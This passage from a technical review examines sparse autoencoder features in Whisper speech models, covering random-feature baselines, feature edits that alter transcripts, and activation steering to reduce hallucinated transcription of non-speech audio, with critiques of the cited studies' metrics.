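They also found that corrupting the audio barely changed the direction of Whisper small's vectors, but the sparse features that were important for the classifier became inactive. The classifier's score dropped more with Whisper small than with any other encoder.

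Both can happen at once because a sparse feature has a threshold. If a vector of length 1 is turned until its cosine similarity with the original is 0.98, the two vectors are 0.2 apart. The value along a feature's direction, if that direction has length 1, can then fall by up to 0.2, which could switch off a feature that had been 0.15 above its threshold. If the SAE limits the number of active features, features newly activated by the noise could also displace weaker ones. In that case the SAE would be partly responsible, and a classifier that uses the vectors directly should lose less accuracy than one that uses the SAE features.

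### Whether sound classes suit a speech encoder

Sound classes may be the wrong standard for judging Whisper's features. A feature for "m" is active in both angry and happy speech, and in a collection of sound effects it might respond to a mooing cow and a humming refrigerator. It would fail a test based on emotions or sound events, even if it picked out "m" perfectly in speech. CLAP's features have an advantage on such tests because CLAP learned from written descriptions, which often name the source of a sound.

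The results for BEATs in *AND* support this objection. Wu and colleagues counted a neuron as uninterpretable if the descriptions of its top recordings had too little in common. The share of uninterpretable neurons was about the same in every block when only the output layer was trained on the ESC-50 classes, but it fell in the deeper blocks when the whole network was trained on them. The encoder therefore looked more interpretable after training on the same classes that the researchers used to test it.

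The choice of layer also matters. *Listening at the Right Layer* reports that using only an encoder's last layer lowers performance by at least 10 points in about half of encoder-task combinations, and by 38 points in the worst case.

The audit is still useful despite this objection. *Whisper-AT* showed with linear classifiers that Whisper holds information about sound classes, but the audit suggests that Whisper small has no convenient single feature for each class. That is an obstacle for anyone who wants to find the "dog" feature and switch it off. The drop under corruption also doesn't depend on each feature having one meaning. However, the audit can't establish that Whisper's features are polysemantic in general. That would require repeating it with phonemes, words and acoustic properties as the labels.

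### Random features as a baseline

Even a good score is hard to interpret without knowing how well meaningless features would do.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. It compared ordinary SAEs with versions trained with some weights frozen at their random starting values. Freezing the encoder weights fixes which inputs each feature responds to, apart from its threshold. Freezing the decoder fixes the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

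The table gives results for a BatchTopK SAE on one layer of Gemma. Aparin and colleagues used the same type of SAE. Probing accuracy measures how well a single feature predicts a concept, and guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact about a subject without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
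| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs. This summary favours the baselines because it uses the best one for each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Still, most of the probing gaps are small, so a good probing score is weak evidence that training found real features.

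They also tested labels by having a language model describe each feature, then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. Accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.87 for the best baseline, where guessing gives 0.5. But that baseline has a soft-frozen decoder and a fully trained encoder, and the encoder determines when a feature is active. The decoder isn't very random either. At a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction, training can still set a perpendicular part of length 0.6, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. The baseline with a frozen encoder is the fairer test of labels, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

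An experiment on artificial data gives more reason to doubt SAEs. It used vectors of 100 numbers built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, with about 20 present in each vector. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK and the other two found only 7% to 9%, nearly all common ones. SAEs trained on audio could miss rare sounds in the same way, although Aparin and colleagues used a smaller dictionary relative to the size of the vectors, which should make the task easier.

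### What an audio version would need

In the closest audio experiment, *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* compared SAE features with random directions in six speech synthesizers. A classifier given all the random directions predicted measured properties such as pitch and loudness better than one given all the SAE features. Editing the activations separated learned features from random ones more clearly than this probing did, because adding a random direction hardly changed the intended property of the speech, while adding an SAE feature often did, especially for pitch, loudness and noise. The random directions had no trained parts, so they are an easier baseline to beat than a soft-frozen decoder.

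For Whisper, one would train ordinary and frozen SAEs on the same activations, with the same dictionary size and the same number of active features per frame. As with the phoneme scores, an untrained Whisper encoder would be a second comparison. Even random features will tend to be active in bursts that look like speech sounds or events, and some will separate speech from silence because the two look different in a spectrogram.

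The labels need to be finer, marking phonemes and sound events with exact start and end times, so that precision and recall can be calculated frame by frame on new speakers and recordings. Each feature should also be tested on similar sounds that lack its label, such as "da" and "pa" for a "ba" feature. Comparisons between trained and random features would be fairer if both were active about equally often, since rarely active features have fewer chances to be wrong.

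This test is most needed in the early layers, because hardly any of the features in HuBERT's first layer recurred in a second SAE. For phonemes, one could start with the rule that gave Whisper's last layer a score of 0.92 and apply it to an SAE with a frozen encoder.

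## Changing Whisper's transcripts by editing features

Researchers have changed Whisper's transcripts by replacing stretches of the encoder's output or by moving its vectors towards another language. Editing a single sparse feature is more precise and tests whether the feature's label is correct. If the feature stands for "th", turning it down should remove "th" from the transcript without affecting other sounds.

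An edit applies to one layer, usually on every frame. The program encodes the frame's vector x into feature activations f(x), changes some of them to get f′, decodes f′, and passes the result to the next block in place of x. Since the SAE's decoder is linear, the new vector is

x′ = x + (x̂ − x) + W_dec (f′ − f(x))

The term in the first brackets is the SAE's reconstruction error, which is present even if nobody changes a feature. The last term is the edit, so its effect is the difference between the transcripts from the unedited and edited reconstructions.

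### Removing "th" and adding commas

Sadov demonstrated two edits on the same recording. In Whisper tiny, feature 30 responded most strongly to "th". When he set its factor to −1, the "th" disappeared from several parts of the transcript. In large-v3, feature 7744 is active in pauses where one would expect a comma. The transcript filled with commas when he turned this feature up by a factor of 100.

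If the factor multiplies the feature's activation, as his description suggests, a factor of −1 makes the SAE's decoder subtract the "th" direction wherever it would have added it, which goes further than switching the feature off. A factor of 100 would turn an activation of 0.02 into 2 but leave 0 unchanged, so the new commas may mark places where the pause feature was already slightly active, but too weakly to affect the original transcript.

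Both transcripts changed as expected from the feature labels. An arbitrary large edit would probably garble words rather than add commas. But these results come from one recording and two features that Sadov had picked out, and he doesn't report what happens when other features are changed by the same factors. Some "th" sounds also remained, perhaps because other features represent them too or because Whisper's decoder can infer a word like "the" from its neighbors. A fuller test would run the edit on a few hundred recordings, count how many words with and without "th" changed, and repeat it with the features for "m" and "ch/sh".

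### Steering the no-speech probability

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues used feature edits to reduce false transcription, the fluent text that Whisper produces for audio without speech. They ran Whisper small on non-speech recordings and counted a recording as a false positive if its no-speech probability was below 0.5. They then trained a logistic regression to predict false positives from the sparse features. This gives each feature j a coefficient βⱼ, which is positive if the feature's activity makes a false positive more likely.

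They selected the k features with the largest coefficients, ignoring sign, and changed them on every frame:

f′ⱼ = fⱼ(x) − α · sign(βⱼ)

With α = 1, a selected feature that predicts false positives goes down by 1, and one that predicts the opposite goes up by 1. The table shows the false positive rates on three collections of noise and sound effects, using features selected on FSD50K:

| Features edited | α | MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM | WER, LibriSpeech |
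|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | – | 33% | 27% | 51% | 5.1% |
| SAE inserted, none edited | – | 31% | 24% | 36% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 3 | 19% | 14% | 24% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 21% | 15% | 25% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 12% | 9% | 13% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.4% |

The main result is that the average false positive rate falls from 37% to 11%, a 70% reduction, while the word error rate rises only from 5.1% to 5.5%. However, the 37% comes from Whisper without an SAE. Inserting the SAE lowers the average to 30% before any editing, so the edit accounts for the fall from 30% to 11%, a reduction of about 63%. On WHAM, insertion accounts for 15 points of the 38-point fall.

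At triple strength the false positives disappear, but so does nearly all correct transcription, and the word error rate is 98.4%. An empty transcript has a word error rate of 100%, so this is consistent with Whisper writing almost nothing, though Aparin and colleagues don't say what it wrote. The result also depends on which features they edit. With 100 features selected on MUSAN instead, triple strength gives false positive rates of 1% to 4% and a word error rate of 13.9%.

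For comparison, they steered the original activations without an SAE, along the direction that separates the average false positive from the average correctly rejected recording. The best version of this simpler method gave false positive rates of 20%, 15% and 32%, with a word error rate of 5.3%. The SAE edit with 100 features and α = 0.5 has the same word error rate and nearly the same false positive rates, except on WHAM, where inserting the SAE alone makes a large difference. The SAE edit does better at α = 1, but they report no stronger setting for the simpler method.

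### Adding to features or multiplying them

In their later paper on hallucinations, Aparin and colleagues repeated the experiment with stricter separation of the data. They selected features and settings on 61,896 non-speech recordings and tested them on 26,963 others. They also included Whisper large-v3 and Chinese speech, and compared two kinds of edit. With sⱼ = −sign(βⱼ) for the selected features, these are

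additive: f′ⱼ = fⱼ + α sⱼ f̄ⱼ

multiplicative: f′ⱼ = fⱼ · α^sⱼ

where f̄ⱼ is the feature's average activation in a reference dataset. Suppose a feature predicts false transcription and has an average activation of 2. The edits would change it as follows:

| Activation before | Additive, α = 0.5 | Additive, α = 3 | Multiplicative, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | −2 | 2.67 |
| 0 | −1 | −6 | 0 |

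The multiplicative edit leaves inactive features alone. The additive edit changes the selected features on every frame, and its formula has no lower limit, so it can produce negative activations, which the SAE normally doesn't. In Whisper small, the additive edit reduced false transcription more than the multiplicative edit when only a few features were changed, but it harmed English transcripts more when many were changed. This comparison tested only one strength for each method. The researchers chose the additive edit, with 25 features and α = 3 for Whisper small, and 10 features and α = 5 for large-v3.

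The paper doesn't discuss this, but the additive edit adds the same combination of feature directions to every frame, because α, sⱼ and f̄ⱼ are the same for every frame. The size of the addition may vary, because the SAE works on vectors scaled to length 1. Steering the original activations also adds a fixed vector to every frame, so the two methods differ in how they choose the vector and in whether they insert the SAE. Calculating the SAE-based vector once and adding it to Whisper's own activations would keep the edit and avoid the reconstruction error.

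### The cost in Chinese

The abstract reports that SAE steering reduces false transcription from 72.63% to 14.11% in Whisper small and from 86.88% to 27.33% in large-v3, with a small increase in word error rate. The table includes these results, the Chinese results that the abstract leaves out, and some of the other settings. AISHELL-1 is a collection of Mandarin speech. The figures for the unedited SAE are averages over layers.

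| Model and edit | False transcription | WER, clean LibriSpeech | CER, AISHELL-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original | 72.6% | 3.50% | 27.0% |
| Small, SAE unedited | 72.6% | 3.67% | 36.0% |
| Small, original activations steered, layers 6, 9 and 12 | 40.6% | 4.98% | 39.7% |
| Small, SAE steering, layer 11 | 38.1% | 4.12% | 35.7% |
| Small, SAE steering, layer 12 | 14.1% | 4.45% | 93.0% |
| Small, SAE steering, layer 1 | 0.9% | 123.95% | 127.9% |
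| Large-v3, original | 86.9% | 2.11% | 10.5% |
| Large-v3, SAE unedited | 78.7% | 6.55% | 21.1% |
| Large-v3, original activations steered, layer 32 | 82.4% | 4.11% | 14.2% |
| Large-v3, SAE steering, layer 32 | 29.0% | 2.38% | 39.3% |
| Large-v3, SAE steering, layers 26 and 32 | 27.3% | 3.70% | 66.2% |

In the settings that the abstract reports, the character error rate on AISHELL-1 rises from 27.0% to 93.0% for Whisper small and from 10.5% to 66.2% for large-v3, which makes the transcripts useless. Even on clean English read speech, Whisper small makes 27% more errors and large-v3 makes 75% more, although both started from low error rates.

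Other settings look better. In Whisper small, steering layer 11 roughly halves false transcription and leaves the Chinese error rate about the same as with the unedited SAE. In large-v3, editing layer 26 as well as layer 32 reduces false transcription by less than two points but adds 27 points to the Chinese error rate. The whole gain comes from UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, where the false transcription rate falls from 30.7% to 19.9%, while it rises slightly on the other two test collections.

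Inserting the SAE into Whisper small raises the error rate from 27.0% to 36.0%, perhaps because the SAE was trained without Chinese data. The edit in layer 12 must cause most of the further rise to 93.0%. The added vector may change which language token Whisper picks, as edits along the encoder's language directions do. If Whisper wrote English for Mandarin speech, nearly every character would be wrong. Supplying the Chinese token and measuring the errors again would test this.

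Judged only by false transcription, the edit in layer 1 is the best in the table, at 0.9%. Yet its word error rate on clean English is 124%, and its character error rate on Chinese FLEURS readings is 751%. A rate above 100% is possible only if the transcript contains extra text, and 751% requires at least six and a half extra characters for every real one. So this edit makes Whisper write far too much when people speak, while the score for non-speech audio is almost perfect. (The researchers had tuned the edit's strength for the last layer, so a weaker edit in layer 1 might do much less damage.)

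### Scores that ignore the text

The score can be misleading because it doesn't depend on what Whisper writes. The later paper counts a non-speech recording as a false transcription unless its no-speech probability and average log-probability meet OpenAI's thresholds for discarding a segment (0.6 and −1). The score therefore estimates how often OpenAI's decoding program would keep the text.

This is useful for people who run Whisper with that program, but the score doesn't always reflect whether the text is right. If an edit makes Whisper write nonsense with low confidence and a high no-speech probability, the recording counts as a success. If Whisper correctly ends the transcript at once with 90% probability, the empty transcript counts as a false transcription because its log-probability is about −0.1, which is above −1.

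*AudioSAE* uses only the no-speech probability, with a threshold of 0.5. It counts a recording with a probability of 0.55 as correctly rejected, although OpenAI's program would keep any text that Whisper wrote for it. Both studies also use the same quantities to select the features and to judge the edits. The results therefore show that the selected features can control Whisper's internal scores, but they don't show how much text disappears.

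The same edit might also raise the no-speech probability for real speech. The later paper defines a measure of how many speech recordings the thresholds would wrongly discard, but doesn't report it for the edited models. *AudioSAE* reports that steering hardly raised the no-speech probability on LibriSpeech, but one of its figure captions describes the steered distribution as skewed towards 1. The published word error rates wouldn't show an increase if the researchers calculated them before discarding any segments.

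Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, checked the text itself. On 1,168 recordings from FSD50K without voices, Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 89.9% and at least a punctuation mark for all of them. Aparin and colleagues' score gives 73.6% on a different selection of recordings from FSD50K. On 42 recordings of room tone, large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% and something for 100%, so the rate can change by 38 points depending on whether only words count as hallucination. Zolkepli also points out that vLLM, a program for running models in production, has no settings for discarding segments by these probabilities. An edit that only makes OpenAI's program discard more text would therefore not help vLLM users.

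Zolkepli's benchmark also tests whether a model that rarely writes words for non-speech audio still transcribes speech. One version of Whisper, further trained on Malay speech and non-speech audio, wrote words for only 9.3% of the FSD50K recordings. But it recovered 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and it deleted the speech in 58% of recordings with repeated words or sounds. Another Malay version matched large-v3's word error rate of 3.5% on LibriSpeech, but its median character error rate across 58 languages was 105%, compared with 7.5% for large-v3. Testing on English read speech is therefore a poor way to check that a model still transcribes well, as it was for the steering edits.

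Further training can make Whisper invent fewer words without making it miss spoken phrases. Zolkepli trained large-v3 further on non-speech audio with empty transcripts, with or without synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. These recordings teach the model to write "thank you for watching" when somebody really says it. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the recordings, including them reduced invented words on real non-speech audio in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. In the best run, the share of room-tone recordings for which the model wrote words fell to 2.4% (one of the 42), and phrase recovery rose to 82.7%. However, every run made transcription worse across the 58 languages. Nobody appears to have tested how editing features affects both invented words and short spoken phrases.

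### Comparison with attention heads

Aparin and colleagues compare their results with those of *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025), which changed the decoder of large-v3 instead of the encoder. The decoder has 32 layers, each with 20 self-attention heads. Wang and colleagues switched off one head number at a time in every layer and counted how many UrbanSound8K recordings still produced any text. With all heads on, 99.97% of recordings produced text, and 55.2% were transcribed as "so". Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together reduced the share producing text to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on clean readings from 2.12% to 3.57%.

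The paper describes these as three heads, but they appear to be all the heads with those three numbers across every decoder layer, or 96 of 640 heads. The numbering is arbitrary within each layer, so heads with the same number in different layers need not do similar things. The evidence that the other heads are harmless is also weak. Wang and colleagues report that switching off any of 12 other head numbers increased the rate, but only about three recordings had produced no text before, so there was almost no room for an increase.

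They then fine-tuned only the three selected head numbers, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. This reduced false transcription to 15.51%, with a word error rate of 2.19%. The number of outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91, so the improvement was not limited to words like "so". As with the layer 1 edit, the lowest rate of false transcription came with a loss of the ability to transcribe speech: training the whole decoder on the same audio reduced false transcription to 0.01% but raised the word error rate to 100%.

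Aparin and colleagues compare their 19.88% on UrbanSound8K with the 24.10% and 15.51% from *Calm-Whisper*, and conclude that SAE steering approaches the result of further training. The figures measure different things, because Wang and colleagues counted any text at all. For the unmodified model on the same dataset, the two definitions give 95.98% and 99.97%. The gap could be much larger in either direction after an edit, so the figures don't show which method leaves less false text. Further training did less damage in English (2.19% against 3.70%) and needed no SAE. Wang and colleagues didn't test Chinese.

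### Suppressing an error and finding its cause

The steering results show that a fixed change to the encoder's vectors can make Whisper treat noise as non-speech. Aparin and colleagues also infer that hallucinations are not only a decoder problem, since the encoder's representations already reflect them. Their classifiers support part of this inference by showing that the encoder's vectors contain information about which sounds will trigger false text. Given one non-speech recording that triggered false transcription and one that didn't, the classifiers for the SAEs in large-v3 ranked the first higher about 80% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 50% for guessing.

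Successful edits don't show where the errors arise, though. The decoder gets all its information about the sound from the encoder, so a large enough change to the encoder's output can suppress an error that arises in the decoder. The additive edit also shifts features by several times their average activation, even on frames where they were inactive, so it tests the effect of an unusual activation, which may differ from the feature's normal effect.

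A better test of whether the selected features cause the false text would set them to zero only where they are active, and check whether the text disappears. The reverse test would take recordings for which Whisper outputs no text, add the features at the strength they have in other noise, and check whether text appears. Neither steering study reports these tests, or edits of the same strength to random features. The researchers also don't say which sounds the 10 or 25 selected features respond to, so we can't use the features' labels to predict what the edits should do and then check the results.

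Glazer and colleagues used a more specific intervention on another error, in which Whisper large-v3 repeats the same text over and over. They collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tended to cause it, then replaced the output of individual decoder components with zeros or with activations from a recording without repetition. Changing layer 23's cross-attention, which reads from the encoder, stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and changing a single cross-attention head in layer 18 stopped it in 78.1%. Changes to self-attention and the feed-forward layers had no measurable effect, so general disruption of the decoder doesn't explain the result.

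This shows that the repetition depends on particular components, which comes closer to identifying a cause than the steering studies do. It doesn't show that the components malfunction, because normal cross-attention may carry the signal that starts the loop. A transcript without repetition can still be wrong, and the main results don't include error rates for the repaired transcripts or for ordinary speech with the head switched off.
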